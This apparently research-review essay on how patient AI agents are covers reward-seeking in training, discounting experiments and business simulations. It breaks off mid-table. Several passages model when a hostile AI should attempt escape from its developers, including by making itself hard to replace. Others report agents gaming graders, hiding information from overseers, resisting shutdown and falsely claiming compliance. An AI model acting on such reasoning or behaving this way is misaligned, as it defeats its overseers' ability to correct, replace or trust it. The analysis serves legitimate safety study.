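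A tentative 2026 estimate gives a 55% chance of on-episode reward seekers, 25% of beyond-episode ones that guard their goal, and 20% of beyond-episode ones that don't. These figures are for near-future models and assume that a model seeks reward for its own sake, so they don't mean that 45% of models will have goals that reach beyond the episode. The on-episode type gets the highest probability because near-future models probably won't be good at guarding goals, their sense of self seems easy to change, and episodes will probably interact more.

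The on-episode share should rise if evidence showed that models usually think of themselves as a single conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 has sometimes expressed concern about a conversation ending, which is slight evidence that they do. The beyond-episode share should rise if experiments showed that a model whose goal gets it into trouble tends to keep the goal and change its tactics, or if instances could pass long-term goals to one another through notes. An on-episode reward seeker might not resist adopting such a goal, because caring a little about later episodes would barely affect its score in the current one.

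### Reward-seeking during training

Højmark and colleagues tested whether reward-seeking grows as training continues. They took several saved versions of o3 from a single training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents written to look like ordinary internet text. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, they described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished at all costs. A model that cared only about what the leaders wanted should follow them in both cases.

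In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's influence also grew on average across 14 coding tests, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

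The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and the documents seem to have made the models more honest overall, whichever grader they described. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

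If o3's pattern is common, training would make a model's patience depend more on its beliefs about its grader. Researchers could measure this with the same method by teaching one copy of a model that graders reward taking money early and another that they reward waiting, then offering both copies the choice between the $50 and the $80. If their answers differed widely, much of the model's apparent patience would come from its beliefs about what graders reward, and it might disappear when the model thought nobody was scoring it.

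Højmark and colleagues point out that the experiments can't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a way to protect something else. This is the most important distinction for patience. A model that seeks a high score today and one that seeks to keep its goals intact for the next century would both try to please the grader.

### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Developers train models on a growing variety of tasks, which may encourage reward-seeking. Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice episodes, divided evenly among the kinds of task. It gets 1,000 episodes to learn the habits that work for each kind if there are ten kinds, but only ten episodes for each if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every kind of task, so the model can practise it in all 10,000 episodes either way. More varied training therefore gives this strategy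 a greater advantage over habits that work for only one kind of task.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours general strategies such as seeking reward. A simpler model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. Reward-seeking that starts out rarer can still prevail if training is varied enough, and the variety needed follows an approximate power law.

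The same reasoning applies to patience within an episode. Reading the instructions before starting, or testing a program before handing it in, takes effort early and brings a benefit later in almost any long task. Varied training on long tasks should therefore strengthen both reward-seeking and a general habit of putting in effort early.

It is less clear whether this habit would extend to goals beyond the episode. In a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that had no effect on reward became more common when it was positively correlated with rewarded actions, and less common when the correlation was negative. Concern for the distant future might spread in the same way if the models that plan best within an episode also tend to have it. But in the simulation, a trait that never appeared in any action couldn't spread or die out, so training would probably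 not change a concern for the next decade that a model never showed.

### Short-sightedness by design

Developers can also make training short-sighted on purpose. In *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind reward an agent for each step separately. The reward combines the step's immediate result with an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. Actual later outcomes never affect the reward for an earlier step, so gamma is 0 in the return formula.

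MONA is meant to prevent multi-step cheating that the overseer wouldn't recognise. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, because the program was then more likely to pass. MONA didn't reward the test-writing step for the program's later success, so the model had no incentive to make the tests easy.

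In another experiment, a model prepared a loan application for review and then decided on it. With ordinary training, it learned to hide information about the applicant's nationality in the prepared text for use in its decision. MONA avoided this too. In the third experiment, a grid game, an agent earned points for pushing boxes into a hole, and a camera was supposed to stop it after the first box. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and push in more, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

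An agent that learned this way could still behave patiently. It would wait for the $80 if its overseer thought waiting was a good idea, and it could buy a ten-year bond for the same reason. But it wouldn't learn from later profits that flattering its owner on day 30 leads to a larger account on day 60. MONA still doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, and a model might already have long-term goals from imitation or earlier training.

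The drawback is that the agent can't learn good long-term strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Yang and colleagues mention Move 37, a famously surprising move that the Go program AlphaGo could discover because its reward didn't prescribe how to play. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance might well have marked it down. The loss should be small for work that people understand well, such as keeping accounts, and larger where the agent's main advantage is seeing further ahead than its overseer. Letting the overseer learn from how past projects turned out might help, but if the overseer started to approve of steps only because they had led to high scores before, the agent could learn the old forms of cheating again.

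### Demand for agents that run long projects

Commercial demand discourages short-sighted training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes a trend towards models that work on their own for longer, and reports that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. If longer episodes keep producing better agents, as they seem to have done for KLong, a developer that refuses to use them risks falling behind.

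But an agent doesn't need long episodes to do long projects. KLong's score rose by 17 points when it learned to imitate long pieces of work and by less than 7 when it then practised with rewards, so most of its improvement came before it was rewarded for the outcome of a long attempt. Carlsmith also expects that the difficulty of training on year-long tasks may lead developers to build agents from several trained models, none of which has learned directly from the results of a year's work. Approving each stage of a project separately, as in MONA, would suit this kind of agent well.

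Customers' long-term goals are more likely than long tasks to lead developers to train far-sighted agents. An agent that cares only about the next section can finish a long report, but a company that wants the highest possible profit over ten years may prefer an agent that cares about the tenth year, especially if nobody has time to approve its steps. Developers can't wait ten years for a reward, so they would probably score the agent's plans by the results they expect. If this worked, the developers would have deliberately given the agent a goal that extends beyond the episode, even if every training episode had lasted less than a day.

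## The time preferences that language models show

Researchers can't tell how patient a model will be from its training alone, so they have tested models directly. In 2023 and 2024, they found language models less patient than people. By 2026, some models looked several times more patient than people on a standard questionnaire, but their answers were unstable. Models that ran simulated businesses for months often failed to make purchases they had recommended in their own notes.

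### Early models took the money

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as survey participants. The models chose between 1,000 units of an imaginary currency in a month and a larger amount one month to three years after that. The larger amount implied interest of 5% to 200% a year, so the highest offer was 27,000 units three years after the earlier payment. Because the earlier payment was itself a month away, a bias towards immediate rewards couldn't explain choosing it.

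When the two payments arrived at different times, GPT-3.5 responded only to the delay. It was no more likely to wait for 200% interest than for 5%, although it did respond to the amounts when both payments arrived at the same time. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate, but its discount rates were much higher than those in earlier human studies, which were all below 100% a year. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before choosing made it more patient, though still less patient than people.

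Both models were also more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, where speakers can talk about the future without a future tense. Earlier research had found that speakers of these languages save more. The models probably learned this difference from their training text.

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) first checked whether each of nine models was consistent enough to have a discount rate. A model had to prefer some money to none, and the value it put on a payment had to fall steadily with the delay. Only three models passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. These three then chose between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. All three discounted more steeply than the human participants in earlier experiments.

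### A discount curve like a human's

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found that a hyperbola closely fitted GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later, and that it fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. They took this as a sign that the models care about the long run.

The shape of a discount curve is weak evidence of how patient an agent is, because a hyperbola can be steep or shallow. Ordinary adults show a hyperbolic discount rate (k) of 0.013 per day, which gives a benefit in ten years about 2% of the weight of one today. A steady exponential rate of 4% a year would give it 66%. Because the hyperbola flattens out, it gives more weight than the exponential to outcomes more than about 160 years away, but no experiment offers a choice over such a long delay.

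A better fit in larger models mainly means that their choices are more regular. People also discount hyperbolically, so larger models may be better at reproducing human choices, including human impatience.

### Models that think before they answer

According to *Sparks of Rationality*, models follow basic rules of rational choice more consistently when they write out their reasoning before answering, as many newer models do. When Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose between a sure payment and a gamble with stated odds, it nearly always picked the option that paid more on average. Delayed payments remained a problem. A model can work out a gamble's average payoff from the numbers in the question, but to decide whether $80 in 60 days is better than $50 today, it would also need to know what the money is for and what else it could earn.

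Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. Their agents all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each step, the program told an agent how many minutes had passed, and the agent chose to wait or eat. Eating earned one point, and waiting about 20 simulated minutes earned two. Over 19,200 runs, 76% of agents waited to the end, and about half of the rest ate at the first step.

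Most of this variation came from the characters the researchers told the agents to play. The odds of eating in any given minute were 66 times higher for an agent playing a child than for one playing an adult, and far higher for agents that "craved" sweets. When the researchers removed age and appetite from the instructions, nearly every agent waited. Agents gave in more often when they could see what others were doing, and also when they had to question themselves before each decision, although the researchers had expected the questioning to help.

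The agents didn't actually have to wait, because the 20 minutes were only a series of messages. The reward for waiting was also certain and twice as big, so an agent that wanted points and wasn't playing a character had little reason to eat early.

### More patient than people on a questionnaire

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the 27-question Kirby test to four models in June 2026. The table shows the discount rates they measured, the human rates from the original study of heroin addicts, and what each rate implies for two delayed payments.

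| Who answered | k per day | $80 in 60 days, valued today | $100 in a year, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a Claude model, a Gemini model | 0.0016 | $73 | $63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $70 | $52 |
| Qwen3-4B, told to answer as a heroin addict | 0.0041 | $64 | $40 |
| Ordinary adults | 0.013 | $45 | $17 |
| Heroin addicts | 0.025 | $32 | $10 |

An agent with a k of 0.0016 would turn down $50 today and wait for the $80. Playing a heroin addict raised the discount rates of both Qwen models by a factor of about 1.6, which is close to the real difference, since addicts' rates are twice those of other people. But even in this role, the models appeared much more patient than ordinary adults.

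These models are patient relative to other scores on this questionnaire, but they would be less patient than people when compared with the corrected average of human experiments. That average implies a value of $75 today for $100 in a year, while even the most patient model valued it at $63.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then varied the later payment in each of the 27 questions, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the point at which each of the two Qwen models switched between the two payments. If a model had a single discount rate, all its switching points would imply roughly the same k. For Qwen3-4B, the median k was 0.018, about seven times its questionnaire score, and the highest was 0.66. Qwen3-8B had a switching point on only eight questions, with a median k of 0.057. By this measure, both models were less patient than the ordinary adults who took the standard questionnaire.

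Reasoning step by step reduced the number of questions on which Qwen3-4B had a switching point from 26 to 10, because the model often took the immediate money however large the alternative was. For example, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. When the alternative was $85, its reasoning included inflation as a reason not to wait, but no plausible inflation could wipe out such a gain in seven days. The model seems to have applied familiar financial advice without checking whether it fitted the numbers.

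Qwen3-8B made the opposite mistake when it reasoned as a heroin addict. It chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, often because it imagined a patient working on their recovery. It even preferred $54 in 117 days to $54 immediately, because waiting might help with impulse control. Sometimes the Qwen models' reasoning didn't match their answers. Qwen3-4B argued for taking $47 today over a later payment of either $924 or $925, but it chose to wait for the $925.

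### Deadlines and the order of options

The deadline test described earlier, which leading models passed and small ones often failed, was part of a larger experiment. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked each of 30 models 960 questions about choosing between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. With a two-year deadline, the original Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year payment 82% of the time, although it would arrive too late. When the researchers swapped the two options, the later Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gave the same answer in 6% of cases or fewer.

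When the question set no deadline, the models had only the amounts and delays to go on, so these answers are better evidence of preference. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time, and the order of the options had little effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly picked whichever option came second. It chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when that option came second and 17% of the time when it came first, so its overall rate of 55% isn't good evidence of a moderate preference.

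GPT-5.4 also responded to the size of the reward. It gave up $20,000 for $100,000 nine and a half years later in 62.5% of cases, and always did so for $300,000. Waiting was equivalent to earning about 18.5% a year for the $100,000 and about 33% for the $300,000. Most investors would be very happy with 18.5%, so GPT-5.4 was sometimes less patient than a good investment adviser would be. But its choices did change in the right direction as the reward grew, unlike GPT-3.5's.

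### Why the findings changed

Some of the change between 2023 and 2026 is due to models becoming more capable. GPT-3.5's choices did not depend on the amounts when the dates differed, and most of the models that Ross and colleagues tested failed a basic consistency check. GPT-5.4's choices depend on both the size of a payment and whether it can arrive in time.

The researchers also asked about different delays. Goli and Singh asked about delays of up to three years and Ross and colleagues about delays of up to 50 years, while the Kirby questionnaire stops at about six months and often offers a large premium for waiting. If a model's choices don't follow a single discount curve, its measured discount rate will depend on which delays the questions cover. The early studies and the Kirby test used different models and different questions, so comparing them can't show how much more patient models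 have become. The finer test of the Qwen models suggests that the choice of method alone can determine whether a model appears more or less patient than people.

### Changing a model's patience from inside

A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. These numbers differ between text about the short term and text about the long term. Researchers can measure the difference and add it to the numbers while the model writes, which pushes the model towards the short term or the long term. This is called activation steering.

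Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's choice between early and late options mainly to the upper half of its 36 layers. Steering at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. When the model wrote freely, steering moved it from dealing with emergencies to discussing strategy, or the reverse. Stronger steering made its writing worse.

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) obtained larger effects in Qwen3-32B. They found the long-term direction by comparing answers to everyday questions, such as whether a plan should focus on the next 30 days or the next ten years. They then asked the model for advice about taking money now or later, with delays from an hour to ten years. Without steering, the later payment had to be 2.67 times the immediate one, on average, before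 the model would recommend waiting (about $133 later for $50 now). Steering towards the short term raised the required payment to about $417, and steering towards the long term lowered it to $56. For a ten-year delay, the payments required by the two steered versions differed by a factor of more than 56.

Steering in a random direction had smaller and less consistent effects, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain these results. But the strongest steering was a large disturbance. The direction may also represent more than time. Mráz and Shenk point out that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent. Moderate steering towards the long term slightly improved the model's travel plans, which could mean that the direction also affects how carefully the model plans.

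Anyone who can run a model's weights on their own computer could use this method, so users have some control over how patient an open model is. An owner who wanted a more patient investment agent might not need to retrain it. But they would need to check that the agent still accounted for deadlines, because Mráz and Shenk tested how long a model would recommend waiting and not whether waiting was wise.

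### The price of other people's time

Models also judge whether other people should wait. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether a user should accept a payment for a one-hour delay to an appointment. It varied only the payment, from $1 to $25, and the user's country, across 193 countries.

The models' answers averaged about $12 for a European's hour and $7.50 for an African's. The answers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 closely followed average income in each country, which accounted for over 80% of the variation. A measure of how patient people are in each country accounted for less than 30% in every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 therefore seem to be estimating what an hour of work is worth, which has little to do with time preference. An agent could assign a low dollar value to its owner's lost hour and still give great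 weight to the owner's pension.

The wording affected the answers here too. Mistral-Large-3 gave amounts that varied by country under two versions of the question, but under a third it gave $25, the highest amount available, for every country.

### What the questionnaires cannot show

The main problem with all these experiments is that a model that answers "$50 today" receives nothing, and money would be no use to it anyway. Hypothetical questions work fairly well with people because they can imagine what they would do with real money, but a model may have no preference about when it gets money.

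A model's answers could instead come from its training data, which probably includes descriptions of the Kirby questionnaire, in print since 1999, and many explanations of why people should be more patient. Qwen3-8B, the Claude model and the Gemini model all had a k of 0.0016, which explained 93% of each model's answers. The models come from three different companies, so they may share a rule of thumb learned from similar texts. The match could also be a coincidence, because the questionnaire allows only a limited number of scores.

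The same model can be patient or impatient depending on its instructions. It might play a child in one test, a survey participant in another and an adviser in a third, and there is no obvious reason to treat the preferences it shows in any of these roles as its real ones. The most useful test for predicting how a particular agent will behave would use the instructions that agent will have.

*Why wait?* (2026) notes that even in people, discount rates from experiments only weakly predict behaviour outside the laboratory. It is therefore better to watch what agents do when early decisions have later consequences. In a simulated business, an agent has a use for money, because it can spend it on stock or advertising and earn more later.

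### Agents that lost the thread

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model ran a simulated vending machine. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought its orders had arrived when they hadn't yet, so it couldn't restock the machine. After about 18 simulated days it decided to close the business. The simulation kept charging fees, and the model reported them by email as unauthorised. It gave up a business that might have recovered, but it did so because it was confused, not because it wanted money sooner.

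Later models can keep a business going for much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version of the test, which lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished the year with an average of $11,182 in a version with competing machines.

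Language models still often fail to keep more complicated businesses running. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put eleven models in charge of a company's finances for a simulated 132 months. Only 16% of the runs lasted to the end, and larger models did not reliably do better.

### Agents that hoarded cash

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each model $1 million and a software company with no customers, and scored the model by the company's cash after 500 days. A good strategy requires patience, because advertising and research cost money immediately and bring in customers later. Most models went bankrupt. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended their best runs with more than $1 million, but a simple program that followed fixed rules beat them all.

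The models differed in how they failed to invest. Claude Opus 4.7 soon focused on cutting spending and preserving its cash. Claude Opus 4.8 tried many things at first and built a larger customer base than Claude Fable 5. But it became passive once it had a comfortable reserve, and it had no customers left partway through the simulation. Claude Fable 5 maintained a smaller customer base throughout and kept adjusting its strategy until late in the run.

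Cash in this simulation doesn't grow by itself, so an agent that refuses to spend early gives up later income, even though its hoarding can look like patience. *SidConArena* (2026) describes the same behaviour in a trading game where early investments increase later production. Agents conserved their resources and made reasonable-looking decisions each turn, but they bought too few productive assets early on and had little to work with at the end.

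Because the score counts only the cash on day 500, a model should stop advertising shortly before then. Low spending in the last few weeks is therefore not evidence of impatience, though it is harder to justify in the first few months.

### Agents that ignored their own forecasts

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. Sixteen models bought fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days, in 859 runs. An agent started each morning in a new conversation, so it had to rely on business records and its own notes. In most scenarios, restaurants that received too little reduced their orders over the following weeks. The final score included the value of unsold stock and subtracted a sum for lost customers, so an agent couldn't raise its score by running down the business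 at the end.

The table compares average profits with those of three programs that didn't use language models. One followed a fixed buying rule, one followed the practices of experienced wholesalers, and one had complete information about the future.

| Buyer | Average profit over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Program that knew the future | $16,923 |
| Program based on expert practice | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
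| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest of the 16 models) | −$8,667 |

The other 12 models fell between the fixed rule and GPT-6 Luna. Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models more closely, and all nine bought less than the fixed rule, by 5% to 42% of the weight. The runs in which they bought less were less profitable.

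The agents often stocked less than their own notes called for. In 79% of the 136 cases where an agent wrote down how much of a product it expected to sell, it then stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra, for example, noted that broccoli had been sold out for seven days in a row and planned a modest increase, but it was out of broccoli again on nine of the next ten days. When the researchers replayed cases like this with the extra orders the notes called for, the business gained 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

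Agents were even slower to respond to the loss of customers. Customers reacted to short deliveries in 323 runs, and agents linked the falling orders to their own shortfalls in only 21% of these runs. In 4%, they made the link and then protected all their customers within three days. On day 33, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand for the falling orders, and it didn't turn on the protection until day 71. There were exceptions, such as a run in which Gemini 4 Argon protected two customers on day 2, noticed by day 10 that the other four had cut their orders by nearly half, and protected those four that morning.

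### Impatience or bad planning

A high discount rate probably doesn't explain this behaviour. Suppose a crate of vegetables costs $100 and will sell for $110 a week later. An agent with a k of 0.0016, the figure from the Kirby questionnaire, would value the $110 at about $109 today and buy the crate. It would refuse only if its k were above about 0.014 per day, slightly higher than an ordinary adult's. The risk of spoilage gives an agent a reason to be careful, but the replays suggest these agents were too careful.

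The models may have had trouble planning. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested this by having a model find its way through a network of facts to answer a question. Some first steps looked good but led away from the answer. When the model judged each step by how good it looked at the time, it often took these misleading steps, and its accuracy dropped quickly as the route got longer. It did much better when it looked ahead before choosing. Its goal hadn't changed, so the short-sighted choices must have come from the way it searched.

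Agents can also make the opposite mistake and buy too much. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that agents in a simulated supply chain paid too little attention to goods they had ordered but not yet received. People do this too, and it can lead them to order the same goods twice. An impatient buyer would want to hold less stock, so impatience can't explain both mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues improved the follow-through of an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by training it to continue from situations that other models had reached partway through a run. In a business it hadn't seen before, the trained model went back on its decisions to protect customers about once per run, down from nearly six times, and the share of runs that lost over $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. It didn't understand the business much better, since its ability to recognise that empty shelves were hiding demand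 hardly changed, and it is uncertain whether the training raised its average profit. An agent could therefore look much more patient after this kind of training without any change in its goals.

### Real shops

Several models have run real businesses and had similar problems. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions in *Project Vend*, as quoted by Willison, were to make a profit, and they included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at well below cost. An agent that gives away its capital to anyone who asks won't build up wealth, however patient it is.

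Andon Labs later opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written. In September 2026, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

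In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Eight of the businesses it lists had each lost between $18 and $503 and made at most four sales. Many successful companies also lose money at first, so these losses alone don't show whether the agents were investing for the future or wasting their capital. Seeing which agents still spent sensibly after a year would be more informative.

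## How competition and conflict change the value of waiting

An agent with no time preference may still have good reason to hurry, because its opportunity could disappear while it waits, and rivals often make this more likely. Patience can also give an agent more to fight over. In the very long run, though, competition might favour the agents that plan furthest ahead.

### When to act

Suppose an AI agent wants something that its developers would never allow, and it can get it only by escaping their control. It can try only once. Its chance of success is growing as it gains skills and access to tools, but its developers might retrain it, replace it or discover what it wants at any time. Let g be the yearly growth rate of its chance of success, h the hazard rate at which the opportunity disappears, and ρ its discount rate. If its chance of success at time t is P(t), a plan to act at that time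 is worth

P(t) × exp(−(h + ρ)t)

as a fraction of what certain success would be worth today. This value grows at a rate of g − h − ρ, so the agent should wait while g is greater than h + ρ and act once g falls to that level.

The table shows an agent with no time preference (ρ = 0). Its chance of success starts at 10%, h is 20% a year, and g falls steadily from 30% to 10% over ten years.

| Year of attempt | g | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Chance that the opportunity lasts | Overall chance |
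|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 10% | 100% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% | 67% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 35% | 37% | 12.8% |
| 8 | 14% | 58% | 20% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 74% | 14% | 10.0% |

The agent should act after five years, even though the attempt will fail about two times in three. Waiting ten years would double the attempt's chance of success, but the opportunity would probably be gone by then, and the agent would be no better off than if it had acted on the first day.

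With a discount rate of 5%, the agent would act after two and a half years, and with a rate of 10% it would act now. If it could cut the hazard h from 20% to 10%, however, it would wait the full ten years, and its overall chance would rise from 12.8% to 27%. It might therefore do better to lower the hazard, for example by making itself hard to replace, than to attempt an escape.

### An AI that expects retraining

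The model suggests that a hostile AI might act within months or a few years, much earlier than if it hid its intentions until it was sure to win, as people often imagine. It might act early because it can't count on keeping its goal. Training could accidentally replace its strange goal with a different strange goal, which could be as bad for the AI as defeat. Its developers might also abandon it because of a better AI or new company leadership. The first AI to attempt a takeover might therefore be fairly weak, and its failure would warn everyone else.

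How much an AI agent should hurry depends on how much of its goal its successors would carry on. The earlier estimate put the yearly hazard to a model's availability at 69% when models are retired frequently. An agent whose successors carried on none of its goal would face that full hazard and should act immediately, since its chance of success never grows by more than 30% a year. If each successor carried on about 71% of the goal, the hazard would be the 20% shown in the table. If each carried on 90%, the hazard would be about 7% and the agent should wait all ten years.

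The goal may also survive training if the model fakes good behaviour, as the coin-collecting model could, though it might still drift as training changes other parts of the model. A very capable AI might learn to steer its own training and protect its goal. The important question is whether it could do this before it could attempt an escape. It can't simply avoid training, because training is a large part of what makes it more capable. An AI that is only just able to attempt an escape may also be bad at judging when to try, so some might act too early and others too late.

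An AI may gain more by cooperating than by waiting or fighting. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers the claim that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources. He argues that this is less dangerous when the AI could plausibly win a conflict but can't be confident of winning. Such an AI has to compare the gamble with what it could get by cooperating. In his example, the AI's best plan has an overall 12.8% chance of success, so if it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should prefer a guaranteed 13% of what it would gain by winning. If it thinks there is only an even chance that people will keep their promise, it needs an offer of about 26%.

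An agent whose goal can be fully satisfied might settle for far less than it could get by winning. Shulman therefore suggests building AIs whose demands are easy to meet, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what they would get by cooperating and what they would get by winning. These commitments would have to serve the agent's current goal, because a promise to reward a retrained version with different goals would give it no reason to hold back.

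Some agents already resist shutdown or replacement in tests. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models through 142 simulated scenarios in which a person gave an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or pass its work to a replacement. Agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4% of episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Resistance succeeded in 24% of episodes when the agent faced deletion and in 12% when it faced only a restriction. In 43% of the cases of resistance, the agent seemed to comply but never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

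Stalling like this keeps an agent running without a risky gamble, which fits the point about buying time. But it is weak evidence that the agents weighed their chances. The scenarios deliberately pressured them, and in some cases they cited the needs of the task, rather than their own fate, as their reason. Zhang and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which telling agents they faced permanent termination had no clear effect on how often they broke a rule to finish a task.

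### How rivals shorten horizons

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) how insecurity can make greedy people more destructive. A roving bandit who robs a village and moves on has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit would take it. A stationary bandit controls the village and expects to stay, so he earns more by taking a regular share and keeping other robbers out, which gives the villagers a reason to keep producing. He may be just as greedy as the roving bandit and have the same time preference.

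A ruler who expects to lose power soon has reason to seize what he can, like a roving bandit, instead of collecting taxes over time. Suppose a mill is worth 300 and yields him 50 a year in tax. Ignoring discounting, he gains by seizing the mill if he expects to rule for less than six years. Olson thought hereditary succession could help a king's subjects, because a king who expects his son to inherit has reason to plan further ahead. An AI agent would have the same reason if it expected a successor to share its goal.

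Villagers also have less reason to plan for the long term when others may seize what they plant. If there is a 30% chance each year that someone will seize an orchard, and the trees take five years to bear fruit, a villager who plants one has only a 17% chance of keeping it until the first harvest. An AI agent usually owns nothing, and its principal can withdraw its budget at any time. If the agent has its own use for the money, it faces a similar risk of loss and has a reason to spend the money while it can. An agent that only wants its principal to prosper doesn't have this reason, because the principal keeps whatever the agent leaves unspent.

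Races create a different pressure, because another contestant may act first. Game theorists study a simple case in which two duellists, each with one bullet, walk towards each other, and their aim improves as they get closer. If only one of them had a gun, she would wait until she couldn't miss. When both are armed, a duellist who waits may be hit, while one who shoots and misses lets her opponent walk up and fire at point-blank range. If they are equally good shots, both should fire when their chance of hitting reaches 50%.

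If the first successful product takes the whole market and a failed launch hands it to the rival, two AI developers willing to wait ten years for a reliable product might still launch one with only an even chance of working. The pressure to launch early is weaker if the second company can still make a good profit. It also ends when one company wins, so a race may shorten the developers' planning horizons for only a few years.

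Firms that must show results each quarter are under constant pressure to favor short-term earnings. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 American financial executives for a 2005 paper, and 80% said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. An owner could give an AI agent the same incentive by comparing its returns with those of rival agents every quarter. If the agent has a 10% chance of being replaced each quarter, it has a 19% chance of still managing the money in four years. A project that loses money for three years and then pays well would probably improve its replacement's record instead of its own.

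### Why patience need not bring peace

In many situations, people who care more about the future cooperate more. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do better if neither cheats. Players can agree to cooperate until somebody cheats and never again afterwards, but this threat deters cheating only if they value the later rounds enough. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had people play such games in a laboratory and found that they cheated less when the game was more likely to continue.

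The threat of punishment fails if a single fight can eliminate the other side, because the loser can't punish anyone afterwards. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) modelled a conflict over time and found that the two sides wasted more resources when they valued the future more. Winning is worth more to a side that cares about the years afterwards, so it has reason to spend more on arms. Waste also increased with the resources they started with, how fast those resources grew, and how effective conflict was.

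McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, tested a version of this idea on 72 students. Each pair had 100 points to divide in every round. If both chose to settle, each received 50 points and paid a 30-point fee representing the cost of staying armed. If either chose to fight, the computer picked a winner at random. Both students paid the fee in the first round, and the fight destroyed 30 of that round's points. In every later round, the winner received all 100 points and paid no fee, while the loser received nothing.

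The researchers varied the chance that the game would continue after each round. This chance acts like a discount factor. The table compares each student's expected payoffs from settling and from fighting, and shows what the students did.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Students who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
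| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
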